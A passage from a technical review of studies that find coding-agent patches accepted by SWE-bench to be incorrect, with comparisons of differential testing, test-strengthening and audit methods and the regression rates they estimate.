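Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed the full developer suite, so only the generated tests exposed them. (That these are also 11 in number is a coincidence, and they are not necessarily the 11 regressions.)

Wang and colleagues distinguish regressions, in which the code that fixes the issue also breaks something else, from irrelevant behavioral changes, in which the fault is in an edit that contributes nothing to the fix. The distinction matters for diagnosing agents, but the harm to a user whose program stops working is the same. If the affected behavior worked before, as it apparently did in the Django case, an irrelevant behavioral change is also a collateral regression.

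Two of the four correct patches diverged only because the developers had included a change that the issue did not require. The other two diverged on invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behavior. Earlier work on Java had the same problems. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which generated tests exposed differences in 16 of 257 patches that earlier reviewers had labeled correct. Ten of those labels turned out to be wrong. The other six differences were false alarms, caused partly by invalid inputs and quirks of the reference patches.

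### When the issue leaves the answer open

For two-thirds of the sample, the issue and repository did not contain enough information for a verdict. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with matplotlib-25311, an issue about pickling, Python's way of converting an object into bytes to save and load later. A user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not pickle a figure whose legend could be dragged with the mouse. The legend held a reference to the canvas, the object that draws the figure on the screen, and Python cannot pickle a canvas. *V1* (2026), a paper on how models can check their own solutions, reprints the issue, which gives the expected outcome only as "Pickling successful".

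CodeStory's patch sets the canvas to `None`, Python's empty value, when the program saves the figure, and doesn't restore it after loading. The developers instead made the legend look up the canvas whenever it needs it, so the canvas is still available after loading. A test that inspects the canvas of a reloaded figure will give different results for the two patches, but the issue doesn't require the canvas to be available. Users would need it to drag the legend again, but might never notice it was missing if they only wanted to print the figure.

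Acceptance by the benchmark doesn't show that a patch is free of regressions either. *V1* shows a patch for the same issue, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that the benchmark counts as a success. The patch also sets the canvas to `None`, and it disconnects the legend's mouse controls during saving, which appears to make the original on-screen legend impossible to drag afterwards. The issue doesn't require the legend to stay draggable, but many maintainers would probably object to the change.

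In the three-program scheme, CodeStory's patch is a divergent fix because the old program raises an error, the reference restores a working canvas, and the agent's patch restores an empty one. The patch cannot be a collateral regression on this input, because the old program could not save such a figure.

In computer science, "undecidable" has a stricter meaning and describes a question that no program can answer in every case. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) notes that whether two programs behave identically on all valid inputs is such a question, which is why PatchDiff can prove that two patches differ but never that they are equivalent. In the 51 open cases, the difference is already known, but there is no statement of which behavior the users wanted.

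Researchers often handle such cases by convention, such as counting every unreviewed patch as incorrect. *Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes checking whether a conclusion holds for every possible value of the missing labels. The ranking of the three agents fails this check. If only the patches that failed the full suite are wrong, LearnByInteract scores 55.6 percent and OpenHands 49.2 percent. If every divergent patch is also wrong, they score 39.4 and 37.2 percent. OpenHands would come out ahead if most of its differences were harmless and most of LearnByInteract's were mistakes. There is no evidence of such a split, but the published verdicts do not rule it out.

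### From the sample to a rate

Wang and colleagues estimate how many of all 877 accepted patches are incorrect by assuming that the 77 they inspected are representative of the 260 divergent ones. To that estimate they add the 23 patches that only the full suite had caught:

- Incorrect and divergent: 22/77 × 260 ≈ 74
- Caught only by the full suite: 23
- Incorrect in total: 97 of 877, or about 11 percent

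Across 1,500 attempts (three agents with 500 tasks each), 97 patches inflate the average score by about 6.5 percentage points. The figure is 6.4 points in the body of the paper and 6.2 in the abstract, but these differences are too small to matter given the other uncertainties.

The paper doesn't estimate the rate of regressions alone, but the same arithmetic gives (11/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 7 percent. This assumes that all 23 patches caught only by the full suite are regressions, which is probably true of most of them. Without those 23, the rate would be about 4 percent. Counting the three irrelevant behavioral changes as regressions would raise the estimate from 7 to 8 percent.

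A better estimate of the overall rate would extrapolate only to patches that had passed the full suite. The suite had already identified 68 patches as incorrect, including 11 in the sample. Of the 66 sampled patches that had passed it, 11 were incorrect. Applying that share to all 215 such patches gives about 36 more, for a total of 104, or 11.8 percent. By this estimate, the generated tests raise the count of incorrect patches by roughly half.

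Both calculations count every undecidable patch as acceptable. If all 51 were wrong, the first would give 31 percent instead of 11. Both also count a patch as correct if neither method flagged it, although PatchDiff had missed a third of the failures that the full suite found. The 11 percent is therefore better read as a low estimate than as a midpoint.

Sampling error makes these rates more uncertain. Wang and colleagues report a margin of error of 9.39 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, for shares of the 260 divergent patches. That is about 24 patches, or 2.8 points on a rate for all 877, which gives a range of roughly 8 to 14 percent for incorrect patches and 4 to 10 percent for regressions. The real error is probably larger, because the three agents worked on the same tasks and may have made the same mistakes.

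The results also depend on which tool or model writes the tests. In the Java work that Wu and colleagues review, one set of generators exposed 274 of 381 patches that reviewers had labeled wrong, while DiffTGen exposed 143 of them. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini would presumably find more differences than PatchDiff did, including more harmless ones, but human judgment would still be necessary. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs model-written tests against pools of correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup reproduced the fail-to-pass behavior on 59 percent of tasks, but accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9 percent.

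Newer agents could have higher or lower rates than these older ones. Newer models may make fewer careless mistakes, but their accepted patches also cover harder tasks that the older agents failed, where subtle faults may be more likely.

The verdicts depend mostly on one person, and people often disagree about whether a patch is correct. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them. Wang and colleagues report no independent second set of verdicts, so the number of regressions could change if someone else judged the patches.

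Running each differentiating test once more, on the old program, would have reduced that dependence for regressions. PatchDiff gives the model the old program as context but never runs the tests on it, which would have helped to separate regressions from incomplete and divergent fixes. Some of the 51 undecidable patches might then have turned out to be regressions, since keeping existing behavior is a reasonable default when the issue gives no other guidance.

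## Later differential checks: against the reference patch and against the old program

PatchDiff compares an agent's patch only with the reference patch, and it can test only functions that the developers' tests already call. Later tools look for inputs in other ways, and one built for security fixes uses the old program as the baseline instead of the reference patch.

### Simulating two programs before running them

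Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, present FEAgent, a tool for comparing programs that may be hard to run, for example because they need obsolete or licensed software. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, predicts what each program would do. FEAgent works through these steps:

1. Turn each patched program into a graph of its functions, statements and variables. Links record which function calls which, which branch leads where, where each value goes, and which code has outside effects such as writing a file.
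2. Match the corresponding parts of the two graphs and derive a list of obligations. An obligation is a specific question about behavior, such as whether both programs raise the same error when a denominator is zero.
3. Have the model answer the questions by querying the graph. Discard any claim that does not cite parts of the graph and lines of code.
4. For questions that remain open, have the model propose inputs, such as an empty list or a value just past a threshold.
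5. Give each input to two separate simulators, each of which sees only one of the programs. Each predicts the return value, errors, side effects and whether the program finishes. Neither can bend its prediction toward the other's.
6. Compare the predictions with ordinary code and apply fixed rules to reach a verdict of equivalent, inequivalent or unclear.

FEAgent only predicts differences, so for each patch it labelled inequivalent, Kachroo and colleagues ran both versions on an input designed to expose the predicted difference. All the patches came from one agent, mini-SWE-agent running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which produced 331 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified.

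| Outcome | Patches |
|---|---|
| Flagged, and execution confirmed a difference | 94 (28.4%) |
| Flagged, but the difference did not appear | 14 (4.2%) |
| Flagged, inconclusive | 1 (0.3%) |
| Not flagged | 222 (67.1%) |

In the 14 failed predictions, another part of the patch compensated for the change, no input could reach the changed code, or the change had no visible effect.

One confirmed difference, in django-11066, involves a function that renames a type of content in a site's database. After a successful rename, the reference patch clears a whole cache, while the agent's patch clears only the part for the default database. Both versions return nothing, so a test that checked only return values would miss the difference. If the old code also cleared the whole cache, this is a collateral regression, but the study does not compare the patches with the old program.

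Little is known about the 222 unflagged patches, because Kachroo and colleagues did not run them systematically. A second experiment suggests that FEAgent rarely misses differences between short programs. They ran it on 1,200 pairs of short Python programs from a benchmark called EquiBench, half of them labeled inequivalent. FEAgent disagreed with 230 labels, and execution showed that 216 of those pairs were wrongly labeled equivalent. FEAgent therefore missed at most 14 of the 600 pairs labeled inequivalent. It probably misses more in large repositories, where the effect of a change can depend on code in distant files.

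The 28.4 percent does not replicate PatchDiff's 29.6 percent, although the two figures are close. PatchDiff's patches came from three other agents, which resolved a different selection of tasks, and the two tools choose functions and inputs differently. Each tool also misses an unknown share of the differences. With 331 patches, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way. Comparing the tools would require running both on the same patches.

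Kachroo and colleagues call their experiment a regression audit, but they did not judge which of the 94 differences are mistakes.

### Judging equivalence by reading alone

*Agentic Code Reasoning* examines whether a model can judge a patch without running it. This is meant to make training cheaper, since an agent in training needs a verdict on every patch it writes, and setting up each project to run its tests is expensive. The model may read the repository for up to 100 steps and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but it cannot run the project's code or tests.

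The paper compares free-form reasoning with a template that the model must fill in. In the template, the model states what each patch changes, then whether each relevant test will pass under each patch, and explains why with a trace through the code. It must end with either a test on which the patches differ or a reason no such test exists.

Two patches for django-13670 show the benefit. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000:

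```python
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

With free-form reasoning, the model assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that this file has its own `format`, which expects a date, so Patch 1 crashes.

The first experiment used 170 pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same bugs, chosen to include pairs that look alike but get different test results. The model was Claude Opus 4.5. (The counts here follow from the published percentages.)

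| Pairs judged correctly | Free-form | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Same test results | 78 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Different test results | 55 of 70 | 58 of 70 |
| All | 133 of 170 (78.2%) | 151 of 170 (88.8%) |

The template took nearly three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from reducing false alarms from 22 to 7. Missed differences fell only from 15 to 12, and reducing those matters more for finding regressions.

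The second experiment compared 200 patches from another agent with the reference patches. Half had passed the benchmark's tests and half had failed. The model, which could read the tests, was 87.0 percent accurate with free-form reasoning and 93.0 percent accurate with the template. A simple measure of text similarity reached 73 percent, even with the best cutoff for these patches.

The remaining errors were of three main types. The model didn't trace the code all the way through, it guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. The third type is the most worrying for anyone who uses a model to review patches, because the model finds the problem and still approves the patch.

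The accuracy figures don't measure damage that the tests miss, because the paper defines two patches as equivalent if they get the same test results. The instructions in the template also limit the analysis to edge cases that the existing tests exercise. In the `page_count` example, the right answer by this definition would be that Patches A, B and C are all equivalent to the reference. A model that judged Patch A not equivalent because it breaks the empty search would be marked wrong.

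### Security fixes and the old program

Many vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs are memory errors, in which a malformed input makes the program read or write memory it should not touch. A fix should change how the program behaves on such inputs and usually nothing else. The old program's behavior on harmless inputs can therefore serve as the expected behavior, so no reference patch is needed.

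Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, built a tool on this idea. Its main version works as follows:

1. A model, again Claude Opus 4.6, reads the old and patched code and describes harmless inputs on which they should differ. For each, it gives the path through both versions and the expected difference.
2. A second agent turns the descriptions into actual inputs.
3. The tool discards any input that crashes the old program.
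4. It runs both versions on the remaining inputs and records the values that the affected function writes. Before comparing the records, it tries to filter out memory addresses and ignores the order of the writes.
5. If the records differ, it flags the patch and shows the developer the input.

The test set covers 118 vulnerabilities in 40 projects. It has 134 correct patches, which are the developers' fixes or patches equivalent to them, and 251 incorrect patches that stop the reported crash. The incorrect patches are mutants of the developers' fixes, with changes such as a negated condition or an off-by-one error, so the results may not apply to the mistakes that agents make.

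| Check | Incorrect patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the patched program, look for crashes | 6% | Not given |
| Compare, using variations of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Compare, using inputs based on the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Compare, using inputs based on predicted differences | 64% | 18% |
| Same, plus inputs made for other patches | 71% | 30% |
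| Use the predictions without running anything | 79% | 19% |

Both checks used the same inputs, so the rise from 6 to 64 percent shows the value of comparing behavior. The check behind the 6 percent figure flags a patch only if it fails to build or causes a new crash, so the figure doesn't measure what a project's tests would catch.

The predictions alone caught more incorrect patches than execution did. When Sarker and Lahiri ran 2,898 of the predicted inputs, 65 percent produced a difference. A negated condition may be easy for a model to spot by reading. If so, the advantage could shrink on patches that an agent wrote for a plausible purpose.

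A mutant for OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, shows the kind of damage the comparison exposes. The old code accepted a number from a file name without checking that it was within the bounds of an array, which could cause a crash. The mutant reverses a condition and so rejects every name the program can read, including valid ones. It stops the crash and passes the project's tests, but it cannot create files with valid names, as the old program could.

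### Telling wanted changes from unwanted ones

Another OpenSC fix shows why the comparison also flags correct patches. The old code crashed because it released memory when an operation succeeded and then used it again. When the operation failed, the code continued without reporting an error. The developers' fix releases the memory and reports an error only when the operation fails. The failing case had never crashed, so the comparison treats its old behavior as correct and flags the fix.

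To reduce such false alarms, Sarker and Lahiri required at least one prediction that described an outwardly visible change and explained why the old behavior was right. False alarms fell from 18 to 13 percent, while the share of incorrect patches caught fell only from 64 to 62 percent. Requiring more predictions per patch reduced false alarms further but missed more incorrect patches. They also had a separate model judge whether each change was intended, but this gave a worse balance between avoiding false alarms and catching incorrect patches.

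In their manual analysis, only 29 percent of the false alarms came from limits of the tool, which can mistake a renamed variable for a change in behavior. The rest presumably reflect real changes that the developers wanted, so better recording of the program's behavior would not remove them.

Even a 13 percent false-alarm rate can make most warnings false when most patches are sound. If 100 of 1,000 patches were faulty, the stricter check would flag 62 of them and 117 of the 900 sound patches, so about two in three warnings would be false.

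### Adding the developers' tests

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, applied a different check to agent-written patches. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each patch, they ran an input that triggers the vulnerability, the project's existing tests, and the tests the developers had added with their fix.

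| Model | Blocks the exploit | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' added tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 blocked the exploit in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches (32.7 percent) failed the tests the developers added. Only six of its patches failed the existing tests, so those tests gave little warning of the problem.

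Le and colleagues illustrate the gap with PHP's `range` function, which crashed on `range(9.9, [])`. A defensive patch could raise an error whenever either argument is not a string. That would stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but it would also cause a collateral regression by rejecting `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting the string to a number. The developers' fix preserves this conversion, and the test they added checks for it.

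The study does not sort the 33 failures into regressions, incomplete fixes and differences that nobody specified. Le and colleagues also caution that some of the developers' tests may be incomplete or too narrow. The 32.7 percent figure applies to benchmarks that rely on the exploit alone, or on the exploit and older tests. It is not an estimate for SWE-bench, which already runs the developers' updated tests before it accepts a patch.

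### Choosing the baseline

Comparing an agent's patch with either the reference patch or the old program can expose collateral regressions and divergent fixes. An incomplete fix behaves like the old program, so only the comparison with the reference patch exposes it. The comparison with the old program also flags the requested change itself.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete fix that only a comparison with the reference patch reveals. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler miscounted the arguments of certain calls and failed to pack them into a list. The program crashed later, when it tried to read that list. The developers corrected the count, while an agent only added a check where the crash occurred. On some inputs that do not cause a crash, the agent's version still silently uses the wrong arguments. The old program has the same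 fault, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

Their benchmark therefore compares outputs on harmless inputs with those of a reference patch, which they reviewed by hand and stripped of unrelated changes. Without this comparison, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points across 11 agents and 213 tasks. Shen and colleagues also inspected all 18 patches by OpenAI's agent Codex that had failed only this check. None properly fixed the vulnerability. In fifteen, Codex had not found the source of the fault, and the other three used checks so broad that they rejected harmless inputs.

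A reference patch exists only for problems that developers have already solved. For an unsolved problem, the old program is the only baseline, and someone must decide which changes in behavior were wanted. This is easier for security fixes because the crash identifies most of the inputs on which behavior should change. Fixing an ordinary issue often requires different results on normal inputs. For example, Patch A returns a different value from the old `page_count` for 0, 10 and 20 results. Only the issue and the purpose of the "no results" page show that the change for 0 is a regression and the changes for 10 and 20 are the fix.

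## Strengthened test suites: regrading patches that had already passed

Judging behavioral differences one patch at a time is slow, and the work starts again with every new agent. Three studies instead add tests to the benchmark and regrade patches that had already passed. The new tests also apply to later agents. However, a test that is too strict will fail correct patches because they behave differently from the reference patch, and it will keep doing so for as long as it stays in the benchmark.

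### New tests and misread logs

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Given the issue and the developers' tests, the model chose where a new test belonged, narrowing from files to functions to lines, and then wrote up to 61 versions per task. The researchers ran the tests on the reference patch and on the accepted agent patches. Where the results differed, two researchers read the code and agreed on whether the original tests were too weak.

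They found 36 tasks with weak tests, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified (13 in both). One of them, seaborn-3010, required making a curve-fitting function handle missing values. In the developers' test, the x and y values are missing from the same rows. A patch from IBM's agent drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns end up with different lengths, so it passes that test but fails when only an x value is missing. This is an incomplete fix, because the task was to handle missing values.

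The study also found a fault in the grading. SWE-bench uses a parser to read test results from a printed log. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description on the next, and the parser recorded the description as the name. For example, one pass-to-pass test in django-13710 is listed as "Regression for #9362". The parser missed other tests entirely. Repairing it changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and exposed patches that had failed the developers' own tests.

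| Wrongly accepted patches | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the generated tests | 170 | 92 |
| Found by repairing the parser | 64 | 79 |
| Found by either | 176 | 169 |

The last row adds up to the study's total of 345. Only 2 of the Verified patches were found by both methods, so the parser repair alone accounts for 77 of the 169 in Verified, nearly half, but only 6 in Lite.

A failure that the old parser hid is a regression if it occurred in a pass-to-pass test, and indicates an incomplete or divergent fix if it occurred in a fail-to-pass test. The repaired lists would show which type of test each failure was in, but the paper does not report how many failures were of each kind.

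### Mutation as a check on the tests

UTBoost finds a weak test suite only if some agent has already submitted a patch that exposes the weakness. Mutation testing does not need agents' patches. A researcher deliberately adds a fault to working code, such as changing `>` to `>=`, and runs the tests on the faulty version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the suite cannot detect that fault. The suite's score is the share of mutants that its tests catch.

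Goel and colleagues created 1,962 mutants of code that agents had patched in 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The benchmark's tests caught 77.1 percent and missed about 450. The agents' own tests caught 68.1 percent, but only 4.1 percent of all the mutants were caught by the agents' tests alone.

Some undetected mutants may behave exactly like the original code, so no test could detect them. The score measures only how likely the tests are to miss such mistakes, not how often agents make them.

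### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, use mutants to decide which tests a benchmark needs. (Boxi Yu is the first author of both this paper and *UTBoost*.) Their system uses GPT-5 and puts each task through these steps:

1. Show the model the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and have it write tests for as many unusual cases as possible.
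2. Have the model look for tests tied to details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message or an order that the issue does not require, and loosen them. Keep the tests that the reference patch passes.
3. Slice the program to find related lines. Starting from the lines that the reference patch changed, trace the variables back to where the program sets them and forward to where it uses them. Stay within the same function or class.
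4. Find the related lines that no test runs, and have the model write tests that run them.
5. Request up to two mutants of the reference patch. Each must be wrong in a way that relates to the issue but still pass the developers' tests.
6. Have three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch. Discard the irrelevant ones.
7. Run the remaining mutants on the new tests, and revise the tests wherever a result contradicts the vote.

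If M is the set of relevant mutants and T is the set of tests after step 4, the mistakes to correct are:

- false rejections = {p in M : p is equivalent to the reference patch, and p fails T}
- false acceptances = {p in M : p is not equivalent to the reference patch, and p passes T}

For each false rejection, the model loosens the tests that the mutant failed. For each false acceptance, it writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes.

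A mutant for astropy-14365 shows how this can help. Astropy reads a type of data file in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. To resolve the issue, a patch must make Astropy ignore case when reading these files. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". The developers' tests use only the first two spellings, so they miss the fault.

However, the definitions treat every relevant difference from the reference patch as an error. In the `page_count` example, the reference patch changes the result for negative totals only as a side effect. A mutant that kept the old result would still count as a false acceptance unless the vote on relevance removed it. If it wasn't removed, the resulting test would reject any patch that kept the old result for negative totals.

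### One in five accepted patches rejected

Yu, Cao and colleagues regraded 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78 percent). At least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2 percent), and the paper calls these 251 tasks "strengthened".

TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The new leader is live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, at 65.4 percent. All 30 agents changed places, but only 8.4 points had separated the first from the thirtieth, so small changes in score could alter the order. The old and new rankings still have a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order.

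Most of the effect came from simply asking a strong model for more tests:

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First generated tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

In a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 97 (64.7 percent) had their tests strengthened, and the scores of 13 agents fell by an average of 16.46 points. Yu, Cao and colleagues conclude that a harder benchmark does not necessarily have stronger tests. That seems right, but the shares of strengthened tasks in Pro and Verified are not directly comparable, because the Pro sample contains only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the Verified figure covers all 500 tasks.

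### Whether correct patches survive

To check for false rejections, Yu, Cao and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 Verified tasks. In 53 tasks, they found tests that depended on details of the reference patch, despite the steps meant to prevent this. One was pytest-7205, in which the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying raw bytes. The reference patch fixes the crash and happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required that limit, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text.

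The researchers revised or removed these tests before calculating the main results. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not of correct patches.

Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, which is 15.2 percent of all accepted patches. The other 501 rejections, nearly a quarter of the total, come from tasks where the system is known to have written bad tests, so they are only as reliable as the manual repairs.

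The mutants are a weak safeguard against false rejection. The instructions ask for faulty patches and forbid equivalent rewrites of the reference patch, so an equivalent mutant appears only when the model fails to follow them. In the paper's example, from matplotlib-20826, the model described its mutant as a change to how grid lines work, but the mutant only removed a comment. Such a mutant runs the same code as the reference patch, so it cannot reveal a test that is too strict for other correct solutions.

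The researchers also labeled 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the models' vote on 98. That agreement supports the equivalence labels, but it does not show that every non-equivalent mutant breaks a requirement.

Similar methods are already used to train agents. *Arctic-SWE* judged the tests of 5,351 training tasks too loose and accepted strengthened suites for 4,909 of them. The final check required the reference patch to pass and the unfixed program to fail. It did not include other correct patches, so an overly strict test could be accepted and penalize an agent for a valid solution.

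### Editing the reference patch to find untested behavior

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, look for gaps in the tests and then write tests only for those gaps. To find the gaps, their tool, PROBE, edits the functions that the reference patch changed. It applies 32 standard edits, such as reversing a condition or skipping a loop, with ten attempts at each. It also asks GPT-5 mini ten times for a slightly wrong version that a developer might plausibly have written. After filtering out duplicates and variants that appear equivalent, it runs the developers' tests on the rest.

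At least one variant passed all the tests in 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77 percent). The model wrote a surviving variant for nearly all of these tasks, while the standard edits produced one for only 50. Li and colleagues examined 77 of the tasks to see why. In 43, the tests covered too few inputs. In 15, they didn't run a path that the fix had changed, and in 13 they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. In the other 6, they missed behavior that depends on the surrounding environment, such as a setting that already has a value.

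For each surviving variant, the model writes tests that should pass on the reference patch and fail on the variant. A test must also pass on rewrites of the reference patch that behave identically, such as ones with renamed variables or a different kind of loop. A model then screens out tests that still seem tied to one implementation. This left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks.

The rewritten versions reveal tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that depend on behavior nobody asked for. Every rewrite would keep the 42-character limit in pytest, for example, so only the model's screening could catch a test that depends on it.

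The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points, averaging 6.6. The tests rejected 329 of the roughly 3,850 patches that had passed, or about 8.5 percent. Two further runs of the whole process rejected 353 and 312.

Two of PROBE's researchers examined 66 of the 329 patches and judged all of them invalid, although the paper later mentions one ambiguous case. PatchDiff's reviewers could not reach a verdict on 51 of 77 patches. PROBE's tests may be better targeted, but its reviewers were judging the output of their own tool, and the PROBE paper does not mention an "undecidable" category.

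### Different tests, different rejections

Both papers regraded the same 394 accepted patches from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, and both also tried UTBoost on them:

| Tests | Patches rejected, of 394 |
|---|---|
| UTBoost, in *SWE-ABS* | 5 |
| UTBoost, rerun with GPT-5 mini in *Probe to Generate* | 15 |
| PROBE | 32 |
| SWE-ABS | 83 |

Estimates of the share of bad patches range from 1 to 21 percent for the same patches. A rejection rate therefore depends heavily on the tests, and not only on the agent.

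The two methods also rejected mostly different patches. Across all ten agents, the rerun of UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, but only 14 patches were on both lists. Choosing the same numbers of patches at random would have given an overlap of about 11. Li and colleagues reasonably suggest that the methods target different weaknesses. The overlap could also be small because the methods strengthened the tests for different tasks. In either case, the results of one method do little to confirm the other's rejections.

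### A regression in a function the agent never edited

The clearest collateral regression in these papers is django-11276. Web pages represent some characters as codes so that browsers do not mistake them for formatting instructions. Django's `escape()` function does this conversion, and it used to turn an apostrophe into `&#39;`. In *Use Python stdlib html.escape() to in django.utils.html.escape()*, Dufresne asked Django to switch to a faster function from Python's standard library, which produces `&#x27;` instead, and described the two codes as functionally equivalent.

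Browsers treat `&#39;` and `&#x27;` the same way, but Django's `urlize()`, which turns web addresses in a text into links, did not. If the text has already been through `escape()`, `urlize()` must convert such codes back into characters to get the right address. The old version recognized only five codes, including `&#39;` but not `&#x27;`. The reference patch, reproduced in Dufresne (2019), *File unescape.patch of Package python-Django.18994*, updates both functions, but the agent Trae updated only `escape()`.

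Suppose a page escapes the address `http://example.com/it's` and then passes it to `urlize()`:

| Program | `escape()` produces | `urlize()` recognizes | Page the link opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | `&#39;` | `&#39;` | `/it's` |
| Reference | `&#x27;` | Both | `/it's` |
| Trae | `&#x27;` | `&#39;` | `/it&` |

Trae's version leaves the unrecognized code in the address. Browsers treat everything after a `#` as a position within a page, so the link opens the wrong page. The old program and the reference patch both handle the address correctly, which makes this a collateral regression.

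Li and colleagues say that no existing test exercises this path. The developers' pull request updated three checks of `urlize()`, the function that broke, but those checks involve apostrophes outside the links and don't cover the behavior that was lost.

### Did the failing behavior work before?

The main example in *SWE-ABS*, django-10973, concerns how Django passes a user's database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. Django used to pass it in a temporary file, and Bowring, in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, asked for it to go in an environment variable instead. Environment variables must be text, and the reference patch, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, converts the password with `str()`. Twenty-five agent patches leave out the conversion. They passed the original tests but fail a new one in which the password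 is a number.

The patches broke nothing here, because numeric passwords did not work before either. Django's old client code calls `.replace()` on the password, which raises an error if the password is a number. The patches would count as incomplete fixes under the three-program comparison, but the issue doesn't cover non-text passwords, so nobody specified how they should be handled. Converting the password to text is a sensible precaution that a reviewer might well ask for, but leaving it out is a much smaller fault than breaking links that used to work.

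The same question sorts most of the other examples:

| Task | What fails the new test | Worked before? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaborn-3010 | Data with only an x value missing | No | Incomplete fix |
| sympy-12489 | Keeping a custom type of permutation through calculations | No | Incomplete fix |
| django-16527 | Showing "Save as new" to users who may add and view but not change | No | Incomplete fix |
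| sphinx-8265 | Printing `A[()]` | Not reported | Regression if it did |
| django-10973 | A number as the password | No | Unspecified difference |
| django-11276 | An escaped link that contains an apostrophe | Yes | Collateral regression |

*SWE-ABS* does not report whether its rejected patches caused regressions. Two of the researchers classified 100 of these patches by type of error: 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 7 type mismatches, 6 boundary violations, 1 off-by-one error and 4 others. The classification has no category for regressions or for correct patches. Regressions can't be counted from the other categories either, because the paper's example of a logic error, django-16527, is not a regression. The old program also hid the button from those users.

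The "one in five incorrect" figure therefore combines regressions with incomplete fixes and probably some unspecified differences. The paper separates out only the 35 percent of rejections it labels incomplete. If none of those patches also caused a regression, regressions could account for between 0 and 65 percent of rejections, or up to about 13 percent of accepted patches. That range is too wide to test the PatchDiff study's estimate of about 7 percent.

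*UTBoost* and *Probe to Generate* don't report a regression share either. In 27 of the 66 patches Li and colleagues examined, the new tests followed a result through several connected functions, as in django-11276. Regressions are likely to turn up in these cases, but such tests can also expose incomplete fixes.

SWE-ABS and PROBE may also miss many regressions because they concentrate on the code that the reference patch changed. If an agent damages a function that the developers did not change, neither method deliberately tests it. PROBE targeted `urlize()` because the developers had changed it too.

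Older program-repair research counted regressions and incomplete fixes separately. Wu and colleagues describe UnsatGuided, which added generated tests to the requirements of the repair tool Nopol. The tests reduced regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but they reduced incomplete fixing in only two cases and worsened it in two others. Tests that take their expected results from the faulty program protect behavior that already works, but they can also require a patch to preserve the fault.

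Running each generated test on the old program as well would identify many of the regressions in the newer studies, as it would for PatchDiff. But the test must begin with something a user would actually do. If a test gives `urlize()` an address that already contains `&#x27;`, the old program fails too, and Trae's regression looks like an incomplete fix. The old program passes when the test starts with the plain address and calls `escape()` first, so the regression is visible.

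## Audits that found tests rejecting correct patches

Adding tests can catch more regressions, but each added test can also reject a correct patch. The developers' own tests already often reject correct patches. OpenAI documented this in two audits in 2026, and after each one it stopped recommending the benchmark it had audited.

### SWE-bench Verified: the tasks a model kept failing

The February audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 tasks (59.4 percent). The tests enforce details of one implementation in 49 of these tasks and check functionality absent from the issue in 26. The other 7 have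 miscellaneous faults.

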